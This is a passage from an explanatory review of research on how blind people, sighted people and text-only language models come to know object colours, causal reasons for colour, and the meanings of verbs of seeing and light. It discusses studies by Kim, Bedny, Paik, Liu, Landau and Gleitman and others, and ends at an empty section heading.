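In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that they were asking how people learn from language and had never meant to deny that they do. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings, which also produced errors that no person made, such as goldfish with feathers.

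The goldfish example is good evidence that people don't learn quite as this program does. It is weaker evidence against statistical learning in general, because the program was simple and a better one might have connected goldfish with other fish. Kim and colleagues thought that models, too, would do better if they inferred, explicitly or implicitly, from one member of a class to another. So the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

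The second critical letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, challenged a premise of the original study. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis counted how often each of the 30 animals occurred with each colour in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Only 25% of colour mentions gave the animal's typical colour. A blind person who learned from such descriptions would have an unreliable idea of animals' colours, as the study's blind participants did.

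This seriously weakens the original argument. Kim and colleagues had assumed that blind people hear more about features that are easier to describe, but that doesn't hold for colour. Both theories now predict poor knowledge of colour, so it no longer favours inference. Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference theory circular, because people must first learn about kinds, probably from language. That objection is less convincing, because inference always needs premises, and someone who hears just once that ostriches are birds can infer several things about how they look.

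Kim, Elli and Bedny, in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, replied that many of the phrases in the subtitles referred to something other than ordinary animals, such as "black sheep", the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel. When the blind participants labelled their colour piles, they still gave animals their typical colours more often than atypical ones. Listeners understand that "this crow is white" reports an exception and that "crows are black" states a rule.

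The reply shows that blind people don't just absorb whichever colour they hear most often. However, a person who discounts "black sheep" and remembers "crows are black" is still learning from descriptions, though intelligently. The reply therefore gives description a larger role than the original study did. The belief that hippos are furry remains the best evidence for inference, since it is hard to imagine that anyone had told the participants this.

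### Knowing a colour without using it

Blind people may know more about the colours of familiar things. Kim and colleagues mention Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied. She knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) tested whether blind adults use what they know about colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025), most of the blind participants named the colours of fruit accurately but didn't use colour to sort the fruit. Even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow gave colour less weight than sighted people did. Otherwise, the blind participants judged the similarity of common objects much as sighted people did, with a correlation above 0.88.

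A sighted shopper can find the lemons by looking for something yellow, while a blind shopper has little use for knowing their colour outside conversation. Sighted and blind people may also think about animals differently. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, sighted people seemed to rely partly on appearance when they judged how similar birds were. So a person can know an object's colour without it playing much part in how they think about the object. A language model's correct answer about colour likewise doesn't show whether colour plays much part in how the model represents the object.

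### Green bananas

The subtitles that Ostarek and colleagues examined show reporting bias, people's tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured its effect on language models in *The World of an Octopus*. In a huge collection of digitised books, they found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana", or 432 times for every 100. A program that relied on these two counts alone would put the probability of yellow at 19%.

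To get the right answers, Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 basic colours. Their dataset, CoDa, includes 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. The rest have a few typical colours, like apples, or can be almost any colour, like shirts. Writers mention an object's colour less often when it is predictable. In the books, a colour word came directly before the object's name about 6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, and about 20% of the time for those that can be almost any colour.

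For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often preceded the object's name in the books gave the correct answer 43.9% of the time. The best text-only models that Paik and colleagues tested did no better. The models' answers were also closer to the word counts than to people's judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text.

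Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) seemed to confirm this in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They tested models' knowledge of the colour, shape, material and size of more than 5,000 things, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. But the models in both studies were small by later standards.

### What larger models changed

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger text-only models on the CoDa objects. They had each model complete a sentence of the form "It is known that most carrots have the color…" and compared the probabilities it gave to the 11 colours. The figures below are for the 198 objects with one typical colour. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM first received five completed examples.

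| Source of the answer | Approximate parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | none | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The largest models got nearly twice as many colours right as the word counts did. These scores may be too low, because Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, which was calling a picnic basket red. The other nine involved ambiguous questions or problems with the dataset. GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it came out the year before CoDa.

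However, the examples helped a great deal. Without them, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and PaLM only 53.0%. PaLM had evidently learned many colours that it didn't produce when given only the sentence to complete.

So for object colours, the limit that Paik and colleagues considered inherent to text was mostly a limit of small models. Even GPT-3 and PaLM are now several generations old.

Newer studies have moved on to harder questions. In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have, such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, and individual sighted participants' at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of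 individual people at about 0.50, whether they were blind or sighted. (The researchers describe this version of GPT-4 as text-only, which remains uncertain.)

Text-only models also encode something about shape. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that these models can write code that draws objects and whole scenes. Other researchers used images made this way to train vision programs, which then worked on real photographs.

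Han and colleagues also tested which kinds of text best prepare a model to use images. They trained 16 models of the same size, each on a different kind of text, then connected each to an image-processing program and trained it briefly with pictures. On tests that depend heavily on vision, the best models were those trained on either text full of reasoning, such as computer code and mathematics, or text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. In further experiments, a small amount of text about the visible world was crucial, but adding more soon made little difference. These tests measure how well a model learns to use images, which is not quite the same as what it knew about how things look beforehand.

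*What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (2022) provides more direct evidence that the choice of text matters. On tests of visual common sense, including the colours of familiar things, text-only models trained on visually descriptive text did about as well as models trained on images too.

### How a model could recover an unstated colour

A model trained on captioned images can easily get around reporting bias when learning colours. As *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains, black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, so a model can learn what "black" looks like from one object and recognise it in another. It can learn "yellow" from captions for taxis and then see that bananas are yellow, even if no caption says so. A text-only model can't do this, because it has no picture of a banana to check. Even with images, the same paper argues, reporting bias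 remains a serious obstacle for harder concepts such as "before", because a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam.

A text-only model can learn from more than pairs of neighbouring words. The phrase "green banana" is little help in predicting how a sentence beginning "most bananas are" will continue. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn how words such as "most" are used, including that unusual colours seldom appear with them. A model that had learned this would separate rules from exceptions, much as Kim and colleagues believe blind listeners do.

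The colour may also appear further from the noun. A recipe might include the instruction to wait until the bananas have lost their green and turned yellow, which a count of two-word and three-word phrases would miss. Because the text does state the colour, the model may only be recalling a passage that resembles the question.

A model can learn colours less directly through second-order co-occurrence. If writers describe the same kinds of paint and dresses as "canary", "lemon" and "yellow", a model can connect canaries with yellow without reading that canaries are yellow. It can also infer a thing's colour from its kind, but only where kind predicts colour. This would work for an unfamiliar leafy vegetable, which is probably green, but would fail for most of the animals in Kim and colleagues' study.

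Liu and colleagues didn't test which of these routes the models had used, but they found evidence against simple counting. Between the 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the correlation with people's judgments for all 521 objects rose from 0.47 to 0.62, while the correlation with the word counts fell from 0.57 to 0.56. If the larger model had only been better at reproducing the counts, its correlation with them would have risen. But the counts came from books, not from GPT-3's actual training text, so the result can't show how many of the colours the model inferred and how many it had read.

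## Why things have the colours they have

Causal knowledge of colour means knowing why a thing has its colour, and therefore whether another thing of the same kind is likely to share it. Strawberries turn red as they ripen, so two ripe strawberries will probably match. Car makers offer different colours to suit different buyers, so two cars probably won't. Factories make stop signs too, but stop signs match because drivers have to recognise them. A person can understand all this without knowing what colour a stop sign is, or know that stop signs are red without knowing why.

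Psychologists call this kind of everyday causal understanding an intuitive theory. People use intuitive theories to work out things they haven't observed, so a blind person with one for colour could answer questions about objects nobody has described to them.

### Bananas, cars and stop signs

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Twenty adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Some objects were natural, such as lemons. Others were manufactured, either with a colour that serves a purpose, such as stop signs, or with one that doesn't, such as cars.

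In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while almost all sighted participants did. Blind participants were also less likely to say that stop signs are red, and they agreed less with one another about all three types of object.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups gave higher ratings to natural things and to things like stop signs than to things like cars. The ratings reversed when the researchers asked whether two people would use an object for the same purpose, since two people will probably both drive a car but may do different things with a leaf. So the participants weren't simply assuming that natural things are alike in every way.

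*Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, a Neuroscience News article, slightly overstates the result by calling blind and sighted people's judgments identical. For real objects, the contrast between natural things and things like cars was reliably smaller among blind participants, by about a quarter on the scale used in the statistical analysis.

### A green gem from an imaginary island

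The strictest part of the study used invented objects. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people had their own language, tools and customs. One object they found there was an Enly, a green gem that the islanders used for power. Participants then judged how likely it was that the next Enly would also be green.

Participants could not have seen or heard of an Enly, so they had to reason about its colour. An Enly is a gem, and gems form in nature. A gem's colour comes from its chemistry, and gems of the same kind have much the same chemistry, so if one Enly is green, the next is probably green too. Someone who has never seen green can follow this reasoning just as well.

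Another object was the Kanpa, a yellow device for spraying odourless chemicals in the home. The islanders could presumably make Kanpas in any colour, so the next one might be blue. But if they had chosen yellow to warn people about a chemical they can't smell, the next one would probably be yellow too.

Blind and sighted participants gave very similar ratings for the invented objects, and this time the contrast between natural and manufactured things was about as large in both groups. Memories of real lemons and cars may have sharpened sighted people's earlier ratings, but they had no memories of invented objects such as Enlys.

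Participants made finer distinctions than they could have with a simple rule that natural things match and manufactured things don't. That rule would get many of these answers right, but it fails for stop signs. The researchers had other people rate how much the colour of each real manufactured object matters to its function. The more it mattered, the more participants expected two examples to match, with a correlation of 0.60 for the blind group and 0.55 for the sighted group. For nine invented objects, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.73, but with so few objects the blind group's result could be chance.

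When participants explained why things have their colours, about a third of each group said that natural things just are that way, and a similar share described a process such as photosynthesis. Barratt reports that for things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility.

Polar bears produced the most revealing explanations. All the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. The blind participants were wrong about the colour but had a sensible reason for it. (Some may have been half-remembering a fact, because polar bears have black skin under their fur and popular accounts often say that it absorbs heat.)

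In her statement for the National Eye Institute, Bedny concludes that talking to people "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts." Kim made the same point in posts that appear in New Savanna's *Theories of color among blind people* (2021), saying that people learn the "why" even when they don't learn the "what". This is plausible because a person needs to hear about bananas to learn that they are yellow, but can learn that some colours have a purpose from conversations about fruit, paint, uniforms or road signs.

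The comparison between the two kinds of knowledge isn't quite fair, though. A person naming a banana's colour has to pick one answer from about a dozen, but can do well on the ratings just by expecting bananas to match more often than cars. Someone with only a vague understanding would therefore do well on the ratings and poorly on the naming. So the study shows that blind people have causal knowledge of colour, but it is weaker evidence that they learn causes more easily than facts.

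### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

In the study of colourfulness mentioned earlier, Hauptman and colleagues tested whether people can work out how colourful an object is from what it is for. They used 60 objects in 30 pairs with similar shapes. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other. The pairs included a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Nineteen adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a supposedly text-only version of GPT-4 estimated how many colours each object had.

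Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from having many, and the effect was about the same size for all three. A separate group of 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job. These ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind participants' estimates and at 0.84 with the sighted participants'.

To measure agreement, the researchers then correlated each person's estimates for all 60 objects with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, and with GPT-4's. They also subtracted one object's estimate from the other's in each pair, and checked whether the same pairs had large differences for blind people, sighted people and GPT-4. Because the two objects in a pair have similar shapes, the subtraction removes any effect of shape.

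| Comparison | Individual people's estimates | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an object's colours from its maker's intentions, while sighted people also use their memories of similar objects. They think GPT-4 learns about colourfulness differently from people. They suggest it may rely more on memorised text, but leave open whether it has something like a causal model.

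The individual estimates are weak evidence that GPT-4 differs from people. The figures of 0.72 and 0.59 compare one person with the average of 40 others, which is easier to agree with than a single person. The fairer question is whether GPT-4 agrees with a person as well as another person would. The answer follows from Kendall's W, a measure of agreement within a group that runs from 0 to 1. For a group of m people:

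average correlation between two people = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

W was 0.54 for the 19 blind participants, which gives an average correlation between pairs of participants of (19 × 0.54 − 1) / 18, or about 0.51. For the 19 sighted participants outside the reference group, W was 0.57, which gives an average of about 0.55. GPT-4's correlation with individual people was 0.50, so it agreed with a typical participant nearly as well as two participants agreed with each other.

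GPT-4's differences within pairs correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people and at 0.23 with those of sighted people. With just 30 pairs, the true value of the second correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.55. A rough test based on the published figures suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the gap is probably real, but the study needs repeating.

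Hauptman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. It seems to suggest at least as strongly that they learn from it in similar ways. Blind people agreed with GPT-4 about as well as with sighted people. We would expect this if blind people and GPT-4 had both learned about these objects from language, while sighted people had also seen them.

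### Intentions, associations and memory

The evidence that blind people reason about makers' intentions is also indirect. People associate fairy tales with children, and children with bright colours, so word association alone would give the same answer as thinking about what a publisher wants. A blind person may also have heard someone describe a fairy-tale book, or may know that picture books are colourful and assume that fairy-tale books are too.

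Participants' explanations support the researchers' view but don't prove it. One blind participant said that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that "the ones we own are colorful." But participants gave these reasons after making their estimates, and people can justify an answer they reached in some other way.

GPT-4's explanations show that such statements may reveal little. For the fairy-tale book, GPT-4 mentioned illustrations that make the stories more engaging, a reason about purpose much like the blind participant's. Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", although a text-only model has seen no manuals.

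GPT-4's oddest estimate was for scrapbooking tape. It was 4.75 standard deviations above the model's own average, while blind people's estimates were slightly above their average and sighted people's were slightly below theirs. Hauptman and colleagues cite this as an answer that no person would give. But shops often sell the tape in sets of many colours, and GPT-4 may have estimated the number of colours in a set rather than on one roll.

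Invented objects could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose islanders make two kinds of children's book, one with pages meant to catch children's attention and one with pages that children are meant to ignore while they listen to a storyteller. Both descriptions contain words associated with many colours, such as "children" and "book", but only the makers of the first kind have a reason to use many colours. A person or model that reasoned from intentions would expect the second kind to have fewer colours, while one that relied on associations would probably expect about the same number in both.

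Blind people can do this kind of task. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny described invented objects to 20 blind and 15 sighted adults and had them choose between two colour labels for each. It would be easy to give a text-only model the same descriptions, and the model couldn't simply recall the colours because the objects are new.

### Tests on models

The closest test of whether a model takes makers' intentions into account concerns function, not colour. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) used stories that psychologists had written about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object to wipe up another. Other versions changed why Jane made it, what she made it from, what John wanted or what he did with it.

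People given these stories care more about what the object consists of than about why Jane made it. This is good causal reasoning, because Jane's purpose affects the drying of the floor mainly through the object she made. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, so it gave a maker's intention roughly the right weight. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3. However, the original study dates from 2004, so GPT-4 may have trained on the stories or on discussions of them.

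In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing words. They continued training text-only models on ordinary text and a small amount of text about eight made-up things. One sentence might state that a "bisder" "chubbles bragely". Some of the things shared properties, which sorted them into categories that no sentence named. The researchers also gave one thing a new property and checked whether the model extended it to that thing's closest relative.

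The models extended the new property to the close relative, giving it a higher probability than comparable properties of more distant things. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Learning to predict words was therefore enough for the models to pick up hidden categories and use them to fill in missing facts.

Larger models, though, did this less than smaller ones given the same text. They memorised individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suspect that this left them with less need to learn the categories. This fits only loosely with the suggestion that GPT-4 relies on memory, since the largest model here had 7 billion parameters and there were only eight things to learn about.

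The experiment also tests only part of what Kim and her colleagues found in people. Their participants expected strawberries to share a colour but not a use, and cars to share a use but not a colour. They had to judge which properties things of the same kind share, as well as which things are of the same kind. The made-up sentences mentioned no causes or purposes that the models could use to judge which properties are shared.

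Researchers disagree about how much causal structure a model can recover from ordinary text. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language contains abstractions built up over many generations, so a powerful enough learner can reconstruct much of the causal structure behind human thought. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tested models on what objects can be used for and found that they had a great deal of accurate causal knowledge. But it distinguishes this knowledge, which people have already worked out and written down, from the ability to build a causal model of something new.

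People may also rely on theories less than this debate assumes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday cause and effect. In one, they had to say whether a bowl of soup on the table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. People often wrongly chose "warmer", though they did well when the soup was on the stove. People got 71% of the problems right overall, and the models tended to make similar mistakes.

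The researchers then disrupted parts of the models' internal workings. Disrupting the parts that responded to particular content, such as soup or stoves, made the models' answers less like people's, and did so more than disrupting the parts that responded to a problem's abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching familiar patterns when they reason about everyday causes.

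None of these problems tested knowledge of colour, and some of the models, including GPT-5.2, had also trained on images. GPT-5.2 got 87% right, so the strongest models no longer share all of people's weaknesses. But the soup problem is a good reason to give the two children's books to blind and sighted people as well as to models, instead of assuming people would reason from the makers' intentions.

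## Words for seeing and for light

Verbs such as "look", "see" and "peek" describe what people do with their eyes, and verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" describe light that only eyes can detect. Someone who has never seen can still know a lot about both. Knowing "peek" means knowing that it requires working eyes, some light and nothing in the way, and that it is shorter than staring and often secret. Knowing "sparkle" means knowing that frost and jewels do it, that people can see it but not hear it, and that it is less steady than a glow.

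### Looking with the hands

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed three blind children from the age of about 18 months to five years. One was the girl who knew that milk is white, whom they call Kelli in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. By the age of three, she often used "look" and "see" in conversation. *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) tested what she meant by these words by comparing her, at age three, with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

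When the researchers told Kelli to touch a table, she tapped or banged it. When they told her to look at it, she kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When they told her to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, then explored all its surfaces when they said she could look. She raised her hands when they told her to look up.

The blindfolded children turned their eyes towards the table. They still did this when the researchers told them to look with their hands, and they did something useless with their hands, such as pressing the palms together as if praying. Landau and Gleitman concluded that "look" meant the same to all the children, namely to explore something with the sense they mainly used to learn about objects.

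Kelli's behaviour towards her mother shows that she didn't think everyone used "look" to mean feeling something thoroughly. To let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. To show her mother the back of her trousers, she turned her back to her, whichever way she had been facing. When the researchers asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put her body between the object and her mother. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) report in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* that she also hid an object in her pocket.

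By the age of three Kelli knew that sighted people see from a distance, in a particular direction and not through obstacles. She also understood that physical things have colours, which sighted people can perceive and she couldn't. Campbell and colleagues mention that she knew ideas have no colour.

These observations come from one child, but Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiments on "look" with a totally blind three-year-old boy, who also responded with his hands. *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* reports that adults blind from birth know more about the conditions for seeing, including that a longer or closer look reveals more.

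### What sentence structure gives away

To explain how Kelli learned this, Landau and Gleitman first guessed that her mother said "look" and "see" when something was within Kelli's reach. They checked 15 hours of video from before Kelli used the words freely and found that the guess was right, but her mother also said almost every other common verb when something was within reach. Whether something was within reach therefore distinguished "look" and "see" from only a few verbs, such as "get" and "come".

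The sentences themselves contained more information, because verbs with different meanings fit into different structures:

| Structure | look | see | give | put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clause can follow ("what Barbara brought") | yes | yes | no | no |
| A thing and its destination can follow ("the book to Mary", "the book on the table") | no | no | yes | yes |
| "At" can follow directly ("at the book") | yes | no | no | no |

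A child who doesn't know the word "see" might hear "Let's see if Granny's home." Whether Granny is home is something people can find out, not an object they can hand over or put on a table, so "see" probably has to do with finding out or knowing. The child never hears anyone say "She saw the book to Mary", which suggests that seeing doesn't move things. People also say "look at the book" but not "see at the book", which hints that people direct their looking at an object and may see it as a result.

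Psychologists call this way of learning syntactic bootstrapping. Structure alone can't teach a child that seeing involves the eyes, because "hear" can appear in the same structure, as in "Let's hear what Granny says". It also can't distinguish "peek at" from "stare at". Landau and Gleitman therefore proposed that children combine structure with what is happening around them. Their analysis shows that Kelli's mother supplied the information, but it doesn't show that Kelli used it.

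Sighted people need help from sentence structure too. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) describes a 1999 experiment by Jane Gillette and colleagues, in which adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed which word the mother was saying. They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Adults given only the structure of the sentences identified 52% of the verbs. "See" and "look" were among the hardest verbs to guess from the videos and among the easiest from structure.

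The adults already knew these verbs, so they were recognising words rather than learning them. Still, the experiment helps explain Kelli's achievement. Watching someone say "see" reveals little about what the word means, so a blind child misses less than one might think.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether text-only models also rely on structure. They trained small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of speech to children. Some models got the original sentences, such as "you can eat your supper when it's cooked". Others got sentences with the verb's neighbours replaced by random words ("you can eat your one when it's built"), or sentences with scrambled word order. All the models then had to choose suitable verbs for ordinary sentences.

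For verbs, scrambling the word order did more harm than replacing the neighbours. It also did more harm to verbs such as "see", "look" and "think" than to physical verbs such as "push". GPT-2's accuracy fell by nine percentage points on verbs like "see" and by five on physical verbs. For nouns, replacing the neighbours did more harm than scrambling, which suggests that the verb result isn't just a matter of models trained on scrambled sentences doing badly on any test that uses normal ones. The models therefore seem to use structure to learn verbs. However, a model can learn which sentences "see" fits into without learning that a wall blocks the view.

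### Peeking, staring, flashing and glowing

Bedny and colleagues tested finer distinctions in adults. They recruited 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people, and had them rate how similar two verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. The verbs included 15 for seeing, 15 for light, and others for touch, sound, movement and gaining knowledge ("learn", "discover"). Each person rated 2,041 pairs at home, which took six to eight hours spread over several weeks. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers slipped in vegetables disguised as verbs, such as "to carrot" and "to potato". (They later dropped "ogle", which most participants in both groups didn't know.)

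To learn how much two groups of sighted people would agree, the researchers also collected ratings online from another 266 sighted people. The table shows how closely each group's average ratings correlated with this reference group's.

| Verbs | Blind group | Sighted group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Light | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people about as well as sighted people agreed with one another. Lewis and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people for words such as "twinkle" and "flare".

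Both groups sorted the verbs of seeing into long or intense looks ("stare", "gawk", "leer"), short ones ("peek", "glance", "glimpse") and general terms ("look", "see", "view"). For verbs of light, two dimensions mattered most to both groups, the strength of the light and whether it is steady:

| | Steady | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | blaze | flash |
| Faint | glow | twinkle |

These correlations again compare averages. For verbs of seeing, the published values of Kendall's W imply that individual participants agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.30 between pairs of blind participants and about 0.28 between pairs of sighted participants. Blindness therefore doesn't explain the disagreement here, although it seemed to for the colour wheel.

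Bedny and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why blind people learn these verbs more uniformly than the arrangement of colours. The verbs may be more useful for drawing conclusions. If Abigail stared at Leo, she probably knows whether he was wearing a hat, but little follows from the fact that red is closer to orange than to green. Language may also reveal more about the verbs. For example, a complaint that a stranger stared all through lunch shows that staring can last that long, and "The light flashed on and off" shows that flashing is intermittent.

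Kelli used "look" for what she did with her hands, while the blind adults kept "look" well apart from "touch" and "feel". The survey didn't specify who was looking, and the adults probably assumed a sighted person, as English speakers usually do. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what the word means.

As with the colour wheel, someone could get these relations right just from hearing which words people use in similar ways. Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that their participants did so, partly because blind people also define such verbs sensibly. One blind woman explained "notice" by saying that you could sit in a rocking chair and never notice its colour. Her explanation is good evidence that she understood the word, but it doesn't show what the survey participants relied on.

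### The same verbs in text

Word embeddings provide a direct test of how far word use in text can produce such ratings. Lewis and colleagues found that similarities between embeddings correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's judgments of the verbs and at 0.63 with blind people's, a difference too small to mean much. So a simple program can recover a good part of the pattern from text, but blind people's judgments are much closer to sighted people's than the program's are.

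*Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) examined each kind of verb separately. It compared the ratings that Bedny and colleagues collected with the similarities between words in GloVe, a program that learned 300 numbers per word from Wikipedia and news articles.

| Verbs | Correlation with blind people | Correlation with sighted people |
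|---|---|---|
| Seeing (peek, stare) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Light (glow, flash) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gaining knowledge (learn, discover) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Movement (roll, strut) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Sounds of people and animals (groan, bark) | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Touch (stroke, pat) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Sounds of objects (click, boom) | 0.10 | 0.16 |

GloVe can't see or touch anything, yet it did far better on seeing and light than on touch. Lacking a sense therefore can't explain which verbs it got right. Writers may reveal more about seeing than about touching. Ambiguity may matter too, because GloVe, like word2vec, doesn't separate a word's meanings. Its "stroke" also covers swimming and illness, its "bark" covers trees and its "boom" covers the economy. (Some verbs of seeing, such as "watch" and "spot", have the same problem.)

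Bao and Hasson then selected the numbers in GloVe's word vectors that best reproduced people's ratings, and tested the selection on verbs they had not used to make it. For touch, the correlation with blind people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.40, and with sighted people's from 0.14 to 0.38. The vectors therefore contained more information about touch than their overall similarities suggested, along with much that was irrelevant.

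The selections also hint that sighted people link learning more closely to sight than blind people do. In the sighted group, verbs such as "learn" and "discover" depended on many of the same numbers as verbs of seeing, and in the blind group on almost none. This evidence is tentative because quite different selections can sometimes fit the same ratings about equally well.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested larger models, some trained only on text and some also on images, on contrasts between sensory words of many kinds. The models scored between 50% and 70%, and training on images didn't help. Most represented visual words worse than words for the other senses, the reverse of GloVe's results for verbs. The test wasn't about verbs of perception, so it doesn't show whether a larger text-only model would separate "peek" from "stare" better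 than GloVe does.

### "Sparkle" in the brain, "see" in memory

If sighted people understood "sparkle" partly by reliving the sight of sparkling things, their brains should respond to the word differently from the brains of people who have never seen. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* tested this with 21 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. While in a brain scanner, they rated the similarity of word pairs, including verbs for light, sounds, hand actions and mouth actions.

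The researchers focused on an area around the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, which responds more to verbs than to nouns. Verbs of light activated it about equally in both groups. The researchers also trained a program to distinguish the kinds of verb using the pattern of activity in this area. In the blind group, it could distinguish verbs of light from all three other kinds. In the sighted group, it clearly distinguished them only from hand actions. In sighted people, no kind of word raised activity in the early visual areas above its resting level.

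So sighted people don't seem to need their visual areas to judge whether "flash" is like "sparkle". The researchers point out that sighted people might use these areas in other tasks, such as imagining a sparkling pond. With groups of this size, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025), a study of memory, did find a difference. The researchers started from the idea that blind people, like Kelli, "see" objects by handling them. If so, their thinking about seeing should involve the parts of the brain that control the hands, and restraining their hands should interfere with it. The researchers tested 25 sighted and 25 early-blind Italians. Nineteen of the blind participants had been blind from birth, and none of the others reported visual memories.

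Blind and sighted participants listened to phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. After a distracting task with musical tones, they heard each verb again and tried to recall the object. Both groups remembered fewer objects from action phrases when they had learned them with their hands behind their backs. For phrases about seeing, hand position made no reliable difference to the sighted participants. The blind participants' odds of recalling the object from these phrases were nearly twice as high with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of the predicted effect.

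Dutriaux and Bottini offer two explanations. Blind people may associate "see", "observe" and "admire" with similar hand movements, so restraining their hands would make the verbs easier to tell apart. Or they may assume that the person in the phrase is sighted, and have to suppress the thought of handling the object. The second explanation fits how blind adults rated "look", but the researchers proposed both only after seeing the result.

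They also report that blind participants with a larger effect for action phrases tended to have a larger effect for seeing phrases, as one would expect if both effects came from the hands. The correlation was weak (−0.34), and the published significance level matches a one-sided test. On the usual two-sided test, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that the hands play some part in how blind people remember "see", but it doesn't yet show what that part is.

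### The cost in early childhood

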